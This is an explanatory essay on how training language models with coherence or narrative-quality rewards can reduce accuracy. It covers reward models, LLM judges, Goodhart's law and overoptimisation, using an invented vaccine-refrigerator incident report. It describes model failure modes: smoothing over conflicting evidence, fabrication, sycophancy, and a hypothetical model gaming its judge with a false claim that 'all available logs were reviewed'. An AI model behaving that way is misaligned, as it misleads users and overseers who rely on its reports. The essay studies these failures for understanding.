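# How training a model for coherence or narrative quality can make its outputs less accurate

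## What a coherence score is and how a model is trained on it

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers build it in two broad phases. In the first, the model learns to continue text from the web and other sources. In the second, called post-training, developers shape how it answers. Much of this work is grading the model's answers and adjusting it to produce answers like the high-graded ones more often.

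The target is what developers want from the output, which here is accuracy. Checking accuracy is slow because someone has to go back to the documents or the data. Judging how well an answer reads takes a minute or two, and another language model can do it at very little cost. So developers often grade with a proxy, something they measure instead of the target because measuring the target takes too much work. A coherence score is one such proxy. It is any score for how well the parts of an output fit together, whether a person, a model or a formula gives it. Training that raises the score may improve accuracy, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

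### The spoiled refrigerator

In an invented example, a clinic finds that the vaccine doses in a refrigerator have spoiled overnight, and staff ask a language model to write up the incident from six findings. Five point to a failed compressor, the pump that drives the cooling. It was not working when staff arrived, its motor winding had burnt out, a nurse had heard it rattling the week before, the make has a history of compressor faults, and everything else on the same circuit kept running. The sixth finding is the temperature log, which shows that the inside began warming two hours before the compressor stopped.

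The log is hard to reconcile with the other five findings. Somebody may have left the door ajar, and the compressor may have burnt out under the extra load. The refrigerant may have leaked. Or the compressor may already have been failing and cooled badly for two hours before it quit, in which case the other five findings correctly pointed to it as the cause. The file doesn't contain enough evidence to tell which of these happened. A report that names the compressor as the cause and omits the log (the tidy report) reads better than one that includes the log and leaves the cause open (the full report).

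### From a grade to a changed model

The training loop has few moving parts, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, lays it out. Take a prompt: here, the six findings and the request for a report. Sample several outputs, which will differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Grade each one. Then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the higher-graded outputs become more likely and the lower-graded ones less so. Repeat over a great many prompts. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and the grade is the reward. The core of the update is

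$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces $y$. The gradient term gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. $\Psi$ is a number for how good $y$ was: if it is positive, $y$ becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less. The refrigerator itself appears nowhere in the formula. Whatever happened to it can affect the training only through $\Psi$.

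Group relative policy optimisation, a common way to compute $\Psi$, takes each output's grade, subtracts the average grade of all the outputs sampled from the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those grades. Suppose the model writes four reports, two tidy ones that earn a grade of 1 and two full ones that earn 2/3. The average is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so each tidy report gets +1 and each full report gets −1. Grades of 1 and 0.99 would have given the same result, so a grader's slight preference, if it is consistent, can have a strong effect on training. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits how much that preference can change the model.

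People are too slow to grade every sample, so developers mostly automate the grading. They can train a reward model on human or machine judgements to predict the score an output would get. They can also use an LLM judge, an ordinary language model prompted to grade another model's output, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). These graders have uses outside RL too. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark paper, mentions selecting training data. Another use is best-of-n sampling, in which developers sample n outputs and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model. With n = 4 and the grades above, the clinic would receive a tidy report, but the model would be just as likely as before to write a full one next time.

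A program can often check the final answer in mathematics and code, but no such program exists for incident reports. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*$ for the objective developers have in mind and $\tilde{r}$ for the reward they train on. It counts human preferences, AI judges and automatic checkers as imperfect versions of $r^*$. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which this has visibly happened, with $\tilde{r}$ still rising while $r^*$ falls.

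### Three things that go by the name of coherence

The word covers at least three properties, and a score for one can miss the others entirely.

Coherence, in the broad sense, is how well the parts of a text fit together. *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) divides it into two properties, using a jigsaw analogy from linguistics. Cohesion is how well neighbouring sentences fit together, like two interlocking pieces. Coherence, in the paper's narrower sense, is whether all the sentences form a whole, like the completed picture.

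Narrative quality here means how good an account is as a story or a piece of prose, such as whether it has one line of explanation, a sense of closure and good style. The scoring guide in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on fitting models to individual users, rates story coherence on four levels, from 0 to 3, and the reward is the level divided by three. At level 2, the story mostly follows but has a loose end or an inconsistency or two. At level 3, "nothing in the story has to be explained away." The scale is meant for fiction, but the grades in the worked example come from it. The temperature log is a loose end, so a grader who applied the scale to incident reports would give the full report 2/3 and the tidy report 1.

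Finally, self-agreement is the degree to which a model's own answers or statements avoid contradicting one another. The full report loses nothing on this test, because "The inside warmed first, the compressor stopped two hours later, and the cause is unclear" is consistent, though unsatisfying. It's easy to mistake an account that leaves something unexplained for an inconsistent one, and a crude scorer may well treat them the same.

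All three properties concern the text and its parts. Faithfulness concerns the relation between the text and outside evidence, such as the log, so a reader can't check it by rereading the report alone. The difference matters in audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen, because a line can fit the surrounding plot well and still describe something the clip doesn't show. The training setup in *READ More than What You See* (2026) therefore gives a coherence bonus only to descriptions that first pass a threshold on a separate accuracy score.

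Accuracy is slightly broader than faithfulness. Here it has three parts: the claims are true, the evidence that matters is reported, and the stated confidence matches the evidence. The tidy report shows why true claims alone aren't enough. All five of its findings are true, and its conclusion may be too, so a fact-checker going line by line might find nothing to correct. But the report omits the one finding that should have made the clinic hesitate, and it states its conclusion more confidently than the evidence in the file justifies.

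A report can go wrong in several ways under pressure to read well, and it's useful to have names for them:

- Smoothing is removing or rewording conflicts in the evidence so that the output reads as one consistent account. The tidy report does this by dropping the log. Writing that the refrigerator "warmed around the time the compressor failed" would do it too.
- Discounting is giving evidence against the main account less weight than it deserves when reaching a conclusion. A report might mention the log and then put it down to a faulty sensor, for no stated reason.
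- Fabrication is a factual claim that the available evidence does not support and the model has made up, for instance a technician who inspected the unit and confirmed the diagnosis.

Sycophancy is fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, even when that makes the answer less accurate. It can produce the same tidy report if the clinic's manager already blames the compressor.

### Two early experiments

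Researchers were using coherence scores as rewards well before ChatGPT. Cho and colleagues trained a generator on roughly 60,000 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and 220,000 business reviews from Yelp. It read the first five sentences of a review and wrote the next five. To grade the result, they built two small neural networks, one for coherence and one for cohesion. The coherence network learned to score a review's real continuation above bad ones, which the researchers made by swapping in sentences from other reviews, shuffling the order, or both. The cohesion network similarly learned to score real pairs of adjacent sentences above bad pairs. The researchers then used the two scores, weighted equally, as the reward for training the generator with reinforcement learning.

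An example from Cho and colleagues illustrates what the coherence network had learned. A guest complains of an overpriced hotel with a shared bathroom and a dirty shower. The real continuation, about uncomfortable beds and incompetent staff, scored +0.37. A continuation from a different review, with helpful staff, clean rooms and ensuite bathrooms, scored −0.20. Cho and colleagues describe the mismatch as contradiction and inconsistent sentiment. The descriptions of the bathrooms do contradict each other, but an overpriced hotel can have helpful staff, and the score cannot distinguish contradiction from inconsistent sentiment.

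There is reason for the same doubt in the generated reviews. Before RL, one sample called the breakfast delicious and, a few sentences later, adequate, which the researchers flagged as a repetition and an inconsistent opinion. After RL, the continuation was positive throughout, but it added a marina with a small swimming pool and a gym, none of which appeared in the sentences the generator had been given. The task required the generator to invent details in both cases, so these additions didn't count as faults, and the experiment could not have detected a loss of accuracy.

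The researchers did not measure factual accuracy. Their automatic measures covered fluency, diversity and word overlap with the real continuation. Human judges rated coherence and cohesion on 200 samples. On coherence, they preferred the RL version 37% of the time and the original 32%, and were neutral on the rest. Even this gain is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers excluded judges who too often preferred the machine's text to a human's, treating them as probable spammers. With those judges included, the RL version's lead on coherence shrinks to under two points and the original model is slightly ahead on cohesion.

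In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) trained a model to write cooking recipes with the steps in a sensible order. The reward was higher the more a generated recipe resembled the real one read forwards, and lower the more it resembled the real one read backwards. When trained on this reward alone, the model learned a shortcut. Asked for a recipe for chili grits, it produced only the word "Here." Adding ordinary training on real recipes fixed this problem.

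A subtler error remained after the fix. The RL model added ten minutes in the oven to a recipe for strawberry glazed pie, whose filling goes into a ready-baked shell and is then chilled. The same model without RL did not. The researchers attribute the error to the reward, which encourages common sequences of steps, since pies are usually baked. One recipe is weak evidence, but it is a clear example of a model adding a typical step that is wrong for the specific case.

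One result in the recipe study also points the other way. Bosselut and colleagues had judges compare recipes from the plain model with recipes from an RL model trained on a mix of the ordering reward and a word-overlap score. One question was which recipe used more of the listed ingredients correctly, and the RL model won 44% to 35%. Using the listed ingredients is at least related to faithfulness, and here it improved along with the ordering.

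### Where the evidence comes from

Training models directly for narrative quality is now fairly common, almost all of it in fiction. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a reward model on the preferences of professional screenwriters, supplemented with judgements on which several language models agreed, and used it to train a story writer. In a test on 300 prompts, human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to those of the same model before RL 72% of the time, and they also rated coherence, creativity and engagement. *POLARIS* (2026) uses an LLM judge to score long stories against a 108-point rubric that includes narrative arc, pacing and coherence, and uses that score as the reward for RL. *StoryAlign* (2026) also trains reward models specifically for stories, and tests them on coherence, creativity, characterisation, fluency and relevance, but not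 on truth. Leaving out truth is reasonable for fiction, because there is no factual record to check a short story against, and Li and colleagues say that a single ground truth is meaningless in creative writing. But it means that the most direct experiments provide almost no evidence about accuracy.

Experiments on related scores fill part of the gap. Researchers have trained models to persuade, to win a user's approval, or to satisfy a written rubric. They used questions with right answers so they could measure how accuracy changes as the score rises. Persuasiveness and approval are related to narrative quality but not identical to it, so how far each result applies to narrative quality is a matter of judgement.

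Researchers can also give a released model conflicting evidence and see what it leaves out. This method comes closest to the clinic's situation, but it is weak for identifying causes. A released model has typically been through instruction tuning, preference training and RL on checkable problems, so if it leaves out the temperature log, researchers can't tell from the omission alone which of those stages caused it.

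## What people and language models reward when they grade writing

Someone who grades an incident report partly judges how believable it is. Extra detail often makes an account more believable, even though each added detail is another thing that could be wrong. Psychologists measured this effect long before anyone trained a language model on grades.

### Detail and probability

The rule that people break is short:

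$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Whenever A and B are both true, A is true, so the pair can't be more probable than A alone. This is the conjunction rule, and it holds however closely A and B are connected. "The compressor failed because dust had clogged its coils" can't be more likely than "the compressor failed". Both refrigerator reports say that the compressor stopped, but the tidy one adds that this spoiled the vaccine, so its account can't be more probable than the other.

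Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's judgements follow the rule that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. In their most famous test, they described an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

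Statistical training helped only when the question was fairly transparent. When the researchers mixed the two statements into a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science made the error about as often as undergraduates (85% against 89%). On a version that made the two statements easy to see and asked for a rating of each, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

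Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how probable each statement is by how closely Linda resembles the person it describes, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. They had a separate group rank the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each category, and the average ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the probability ranks. When they left out the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everybody obeyed the rule that she can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

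Experts in the subject made this mistake too. The researchers gave practising physicians short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One case was a woman with a blood clot in the lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. The options included partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis with shortness of breath. Across five such problems, physicians ranked the combination above the unusual symptom alone 91% of the time on average.

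The experiments closest to incident reports added a cause or a motive to an event. In one, students read about a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction and ranked four possible findings by probability. For half the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The second version is less probable, because he might have had another motive, such as revenge. But 50% of the students who read it ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who read the version without a motive.

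Forecasts showed the same pattern. In 1982, one group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America the next year that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average. Another group estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly at 3.1%. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul, 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, did worse. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another put the chance of both a suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%, more than three times as much.

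These experiments measured judged probability, not coherence, but Tversky and Kahneman connected the two. They wrote that an attorney who fills in guesses about a motive or method may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although the guesses can only lower its probability.

### What "probable" means to the person answering

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that many of these people made no mistake. "Probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible", and one dictionary they consulted gives "a credible story" as an example of what "likely" can mean. When an experimenter describes Linda, the listener has reason to think the description matters. It wouldn't matter if the question were about mathematical probability, because "bank teller" would then be the safer answer whoever Linda was. So the listener reasonably concludes that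 the question is about something else.

To check this, they gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Fifteen of the students broke the rule, and only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. In another study, some students rated how typical Linda was of each category before judging probability, which gave them a use for the description. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. The researchers also asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda would fit each statement, and none of them broke the rule.

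Other researchers who asked about frequencies found violation rates ranging from 23% to 81%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute this variation partly to differences in wording. They also accept that some of the improvement comes from asking people to estimate numbers rather than rank statements.

Several of the 1983 results are hard to explain as a misunderstanding. When the researchers asked 62 of the physicians whether they had read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else", 60 said they hadn't. The forecasters answered in percentages, and the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group of them saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion". The group whose statement didn't mention an invasion may have failed to think of a way relations could collapse, in which case their low estimate was the mistake. Even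 so, mentioning the invasion raised the other group's estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test that didn't use the word "probable". They offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could never come up without the shorter one coming up too. Of the students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which has a proportion of green closer to the die's. Misreading probably accounts for a good part of the Linda result, but it can't account for this preference.

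The dispute over the Linda problem matters less for grading than for psychology, because on either account graders would favour the story that fits. If Hertwig and Gigerenzer are right, people asked what is probable naturally judge what makes a credible story. Graders asked which of two reports is *better* have even less reason to think about mathematical probability.

### From choices to a reward

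Developers who want a reward often show graders two outputs and ask which is better. That produces a pile of choices, and reinforcement learning needs a number for each output. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each output a score $r$, and assume that the chance of a grader preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

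$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. When 678 people working in creative jobs compared marketing ideas in pairs, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) found a gap of 0.45 between the best and worst language models, which gives the best model a 61% chance of being preferred over the worst. These chances depend only on the gap between scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change them.

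Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used this formula to train a reward model for short stories. They took an existing language model and added a final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Then they adjusted the whole network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible over many pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

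The loss is large when the rejected output has the higher score and approaches zero as the chosen one pulls ahead.

Suppose four graders compare the tidy report with the full one, and three prefer the tidy one. If the reward model starts by scoring the reports equally, it predicts a 50% chance of either choice, and the loss is 0.69 for each grader. Write $d$ for the tidy report's lead. The average loss is then

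$$-\tfrac{3}{4}\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{4}\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 3/4$, or $d = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. At that point the average loss is 0.56, and the tidy report leads by 1.10.

The fourth grader may have preferred the full report because it mentioned the temperature log, but the formula doesn't include that reason. The dissenting vote only makes the gap between the two scores smaller. If all four graders had agreed, the loss would have kept falling as the gap widened. Even the smaller gap may not help much later, because group relative policy optimisation can turn a slight preference into a strong push. Real outputs differ in many other ways, which would partly hide a very small gap, but a consistent majority would still set the direction of training.

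### Evidence that isn't in the text

Suppose a second clinic has the same accident with the same compressor, but its temperature log shows the inside warming only after the compressor stopped. This log fits the other findings, and the tidy report leaves out nothing that would have changed the conclusion. At the first clinic, an identical report leaves out the one finding that counts against its conclusion. A grader who sees only the text has to give both reports the same grade.

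A grader who sees only the text, whether a person or a model, cannot notice evidence that the text leaves out, however careful or intelligent the grader is. An ideal grader could at most grade by averages. If nine in ten reports with the same wording came from clinics with no conflicting evidence, and the grade stood for the chance that a report was sound, every report should get 0.9, including the misleading ones. Marking down every tidy report on the suspicion that real incidents are messier would penalise the clinics whose evidence was consistent.

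Fabrication is a little easier than omission to catch from the text alone. A reader can find an invented technician's name odd or ask for the inspection report, but will notice that a log is missing only if they already expect one.

The obvious remedy is to show the grader the evidence. This is easy in the refrigerator example, because all six findings are in the prompt and checking the report against them takes a minute or two. When the file has several hundred pages, or the model chose what to read for a research task, checking requires the work that developers used a proxy to avoid. A grader who only skims the file can judge the report's accuracy little better than one who never had it.

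Graders also respond to information that has no bearing on accuracy. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which readers rated identical articles as less competent and less trustworthy when they were labeled as machine-written. Other readers found identical arguments less convincing when they knew that a language model had written them.

### How well model judges match readers

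Graders given only the text can reward only what is on the page. The best measurements of which features they reward come from fiction, so they cover narrative quality without any check on truth.

Fein and colleagues collected stories from a Reddit forum where users write short fiction in response to shared prompts and vote for the stories they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt and kept only pairs with a clear difference in votes. The story with more votes also had to be the newer one, so that its lead couldn't be due to having had longer to collect votes. This gave 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The test was to pick the story with more votes, and random guessing would be right half the time.

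| Grader | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Best reward models trained on the pairs | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |

The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. They were also graded against votes, which Fein and colleagues admit are a noisy measure of quality because humour, timing and an author's reputation affect them too. Some of the disagreement between the judges and the votes may therefore come from this noise rather than from the judges' mistakes.

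Asking a judge to reason first is a common way to improve it in mathematics and code. Here it made the trained models worse. A reward model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing reached only 72%.

In the raw pairs of stories, the more popular one was also the longer one 65% of the time. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. When they trained a reward model without this step, it exaggerated readers' preference, strongly favoring the longer story in most cases. A model trained with that reward model could score higher by writing more.

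Many of the winning stories had a twist or a surprising joke, and in a simple statistical model, votes were associated with introspection, wit and warm family scenes. Some losing stories were incoherent, but that wasn't what generally set them apart. This complicates the idea that graders simply reward coherence. Readers of fiction often reward surprise, and people may prefer one neat explanation more strongly in reports, where they want an answer, than in stories. The data include no reports, so they can't settle this.

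The trained reward model did not generalize well. On five sets of comparisons from other researchers, mostly involving edited drafts by language models, it scored between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. In another test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories for 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. They chose the one it ranked best 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues treat this as support for the model. The result is better than chance, but the margin is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of a ranking.

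Other comparisons found similar results. Bhat and colleagues, who work for the company Springboards.ai, compared three LLM judges with the rankings from their marketing study and found weak, inconsistent correlations. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) compared GPT-5 with a small model trained to predict how individual experts would answer yes-or-no questions about a story's creativity. The small model did better on every measure except precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. However, the paper also reports that GPT-5's "yes" answers were almost always wrong, which is hard to reconcile with good precision, so the comparison needs some caution.

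Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) note in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that people in controlled studies often rate work by language models above work by humans, even though that work can seem generic and hollow. They argue that language models systematically produce kitsch because of how developers train them. In their experiment, readers found model-written stories kitschier than human-written ones, once the researchers had controlled for what each reader meant by "kitsch". If they're right, people can rate a piece of writing highly even when it has little substance.

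### Literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked models to grade prose that sounds literary but means almost nothing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an article by the news agency AFP from March 2026, describes his method. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the literary quality of each out of ten. The most extreme versions, including one that ended with "Photons whispering prayers," were close to gibberish.

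The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated the nonsense above the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. The work had not been peer reviewed when AFP reported it, and the article gives neither average scores nor the number of trials, so the size of the effect is unclear. The models' preference is easier to defend when the text keeps some of its meaning, because the plain version is deliberately flat and a judge asked about *literary* quality might reasonably prefer a strange sentence to a dull one. A high mark for near-gibberish is hard to justify under any ordinary idea of good writing.

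Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate the argument. The nonsense sometimes made the evaluation more favourable and sometimes less. So decorative language can affect a model's judgement of reasoning as well as of style.

Heilig had published a similar experiment the previous August. He later noticed GPT calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. His published examples may instead have entered the training data. Either way, a model that recognises particular phrases may still overrate new ones, so a good result on the old phrases would be little evidence that the weakness had gone.

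Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, who was not involved in the research, agreed that such text can short-circuit a model's judgement. But he told AFP it wasn't clear to him "that it's so very different for human beings". The 1983 findings on physicians and forecasters give his doubt some support, since the feel of a description also affected their judgement of something else. However, AFP reports no human ratings of Heilig's sentences to compare directly with the models' ratings.

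Even if people are as easily impressed as language models, several human graders will have different weaknesses, so some of their errors will cancel out. A developer who uses one LLM judge loses this benefit because the same weakness affects every output it grades. Heilig warns that when models judge each other's work during development, the effect can pass from one version to the next. Shevlin worries about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions, where an author who knew which features raised the judge's scores could add them to a paper.

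## How selecting for a higher score can lower accuracy

A grader's score mixes accuracy with other qualities, such as a convincing motive or a pleasing style. Selecting outputs for a higher score raises the combined total, but accuracy itself may rise or fall. The result depends on how accuracy and those other qualities vary together across the outputs a model might write, and a little algebra gives the exact condition under which accuracy falls.

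Write the score of an output as

$$U = V + S$$

where $V$ is accuracy, measured in points of the score, and $S$ is everything else that moves the score. Call $S$ style for short, although it also includes the grader's mood and plain luck. The equation assumes nothing about the grader, because $S$ is simply what remains after subtracting $V$ from $U$. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), a theoretical paper, starts from the same split of a measure into a goal and an error.

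### Keeping the best of sixteen reports

Suppose the clinic's model writes a large number of reports on the spoiled refrigerator, and that $V$ and $S$ are jointly normal across them, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. The average accuracy of reports with a given score $u$ then lies on a straight line:

$$E[V \mid U = u] = E[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(V,U)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)}\,(u - E[U])$$

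Selecting for a high score makes the last bracket positive, so expected accuracy falls exactly when $\mathrm{Cov}(V,U)$, the covariance of accuracy with the whole score, is negative. Write $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_S$ for the standard deviations of accuracy and style, and $\rho$ for the correlation between them. Substituting $V + S$ for $U$ gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,U) = \sigma_V^2 + \rho\,\sigma_V\sigma_S$$

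which is negative exactly when $\rho < -\sigma_V/\sigma_S$. A correlation can't go below −1, so this can happen only if style varies more than accuracy does.

In best-of-n sampling, the winner's score is on average $m_n$ standard deviations ($\sigma_U$) above the mean, where $m_n$ depends only on n and is about 1.77 for sixteen samples. The winner's accuracy therefore differs from the mean accuracy by $m_n\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,U)/\sigma_U$ on average. If accuracy has standard deviation $\sigma_V = 1$, style has $\sigma_S = 2$, and the two are uncorrelated, the covariance is 1 and $\sigma_U$ is $\sqrt{5}$, so accuracy rises by 0.79. If their correlation is instead −0.6, the covariance is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and $\sigma_U$ is $\sqrt{2.6}$, so accuracy falls by 0.22.

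| Correlation of accuracy and style | Change in accuracy | Change in style | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.79 | +3.16 | +3.95 |
| −0.3 | +0.36 | +3.08 | +3.44 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +3.06 | +3.06 |
| −0.6 | −0.22 | +3.07 | +2.85 |

A developer usually sees only the last column, where every row looks like a success. Sampling more reports doesn't help. With 1,000 reports, $m_n$ is about 3.24, and the loss at a correlation of −0.6 grows from 0.22 to 0.40.

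### What a caveat does to the correlation

The correlation can be negative even if graders don't dislike accuracy. Mentioning the temperature log and leaving the cause open make the full report more accurate, but they also make it read worse. If the sixteen reports differ mainly in whether they do these two things, the ones that read better will be less accurate.

Other differences between outputs make score and accuracy rise together. A careless report may be badly organised and also put events in the wrong order, and a model that understands refrigerators will probably write an account that is both clearer and more accurate. Where all the evidence agrees, there is no conflict to report, so accuracy doesn't make the style worse. The correlation between score and accuracy could therefore be positive or negative, and algebra alone can't determine its size. Measuring it requires checking the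 accuracy of a sample of outputs and comparing the results with their scores.

The comparison has to be between outputs written for the same prompt, because those are the outputs that best-of-n sampling and group relative policy optimisation compare. Pooling reports on different incidents could hide the problem. Reports on simple incidents tend to be both neater and more accurate than reports on difficult ones, so neatness and accuracy may be positively correlated across the pool even if the neater report is the less accurate one within every incident.

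### A score that helps and then harms

The bell curves made the sums easy, but a similar result holds without them. Imagine training that multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\beta U}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ starts at zero and grows as training goes on. Differentiating the average accuracy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,E_\beta[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(V, U)$$

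for any distribution in which these averages exist. The subscript means that the covariance is the one among the outputs of the model as it is at that point in training. If $V$ and $S$ are jointly normal, the covariance never changes, so accuracy keeps moving in whichever direction it started. In other cases the covariance can start positive and turn negative.

Suppose the clinic's model initially writes careless reports 60% of the time, full reports 30% and tidy reports 10%. On the four-level story scale, a careless report scores 0, a full report 2 and a tidy report 3. Their accuracy scores, in the same order, are 0, 2 and 0.5 (these values are invented).

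| β | Careless | Full | Tidy | Average accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 12% | 46% | 42% | 1.13 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1% | 29% | 70% | 0.92 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.53 | 2.98 |

Early training mostly replaces careless reports with better ones, so accuracy rises along with the score. Once few careless reports remain, the only way to gain points is to replace full reports with tidy ones. The score keeps rising, but accuracy falls to below where it started. This is called overoptimisation, and here it happens without any change in the grader's preferences.

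### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated a version of it in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce the failure the law describes. The paper builds on an earlier list by Garrabrant, according to *New paper* (2018), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

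Regressional Goodhart happens because a proxy measures the goal imperfectly, so part of the winner's lead comes from something other than the goal. In the first row of the best-of-sixteen table, the winning report leads by 3.95 points, but only a fifth of that (0.79 points) is accuracy. The rest might be a turn of phrase that happened to please the judge. The report is still more accurate than average, but by less than you would expect from its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents, compares regressional Goodhart to drafting basketball players by height alone, and suggests it is the easiest form of Goodhart to beat. A developer who knows how noisy the score is can discount the winner's lead.

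Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection goes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. Among ordinary drafts, reports that connect their findings may well be more accurate, because the worst drafts are a jumble. Past some point, a report can connect more findings only by linking events that the evidence doesn't link, such as a rattle last week and a warm refrigerator last night. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after extra words have stopped helping. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, had seen models give very long answers where a short one would have been better.

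In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, an experienced investigator's report often names one clear cause because she spent a week ruling out the others. A reward model trained on such reports could learn to give higher scores to reports that name a single clear cause. A model trained to name one will do so without the investigation that made the original reports accurate.

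The remaining form is adversarial, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises as adversaries trying to game the proxy. A model that could work out what its judge looks for might add "all available logs were reviewed" to a report that leaves the log out. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their results might no longer hold once models could use them. Those models were from the GPT-3 series, so the warning deserves more weight now than it did in 2022.

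The example with careless, full and tidy reports fits extremal Goodhart best, but one training run can easily involve several forms of Goodhart's law at once. Distinguishing them mainly helps in choosing a remedy. For example, discounting the winner's score corrects for noise but doesn't help once higher scores go with lower accuracy.

### Qualities missing from the score

A score may also entirely omit something developers care about. Wang and colleagues describe scoring as lossy compression, in which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same number. Equal scores alone would not push a model toward either one. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when optimizing a score lowers an omitted quality rather than just letting it drift.

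In this model, the world has $L$ attributes that a person values, each with a minimum level. A constraint limits how high they can all be at once, so raising one eventually means lowering another. The person can give the machine a proxy based on only some of the attributes. If the machine optimises this proxy fully and settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum.

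When the machine has finished optimising, every attribute missing from the proxy must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, which would increase the score.

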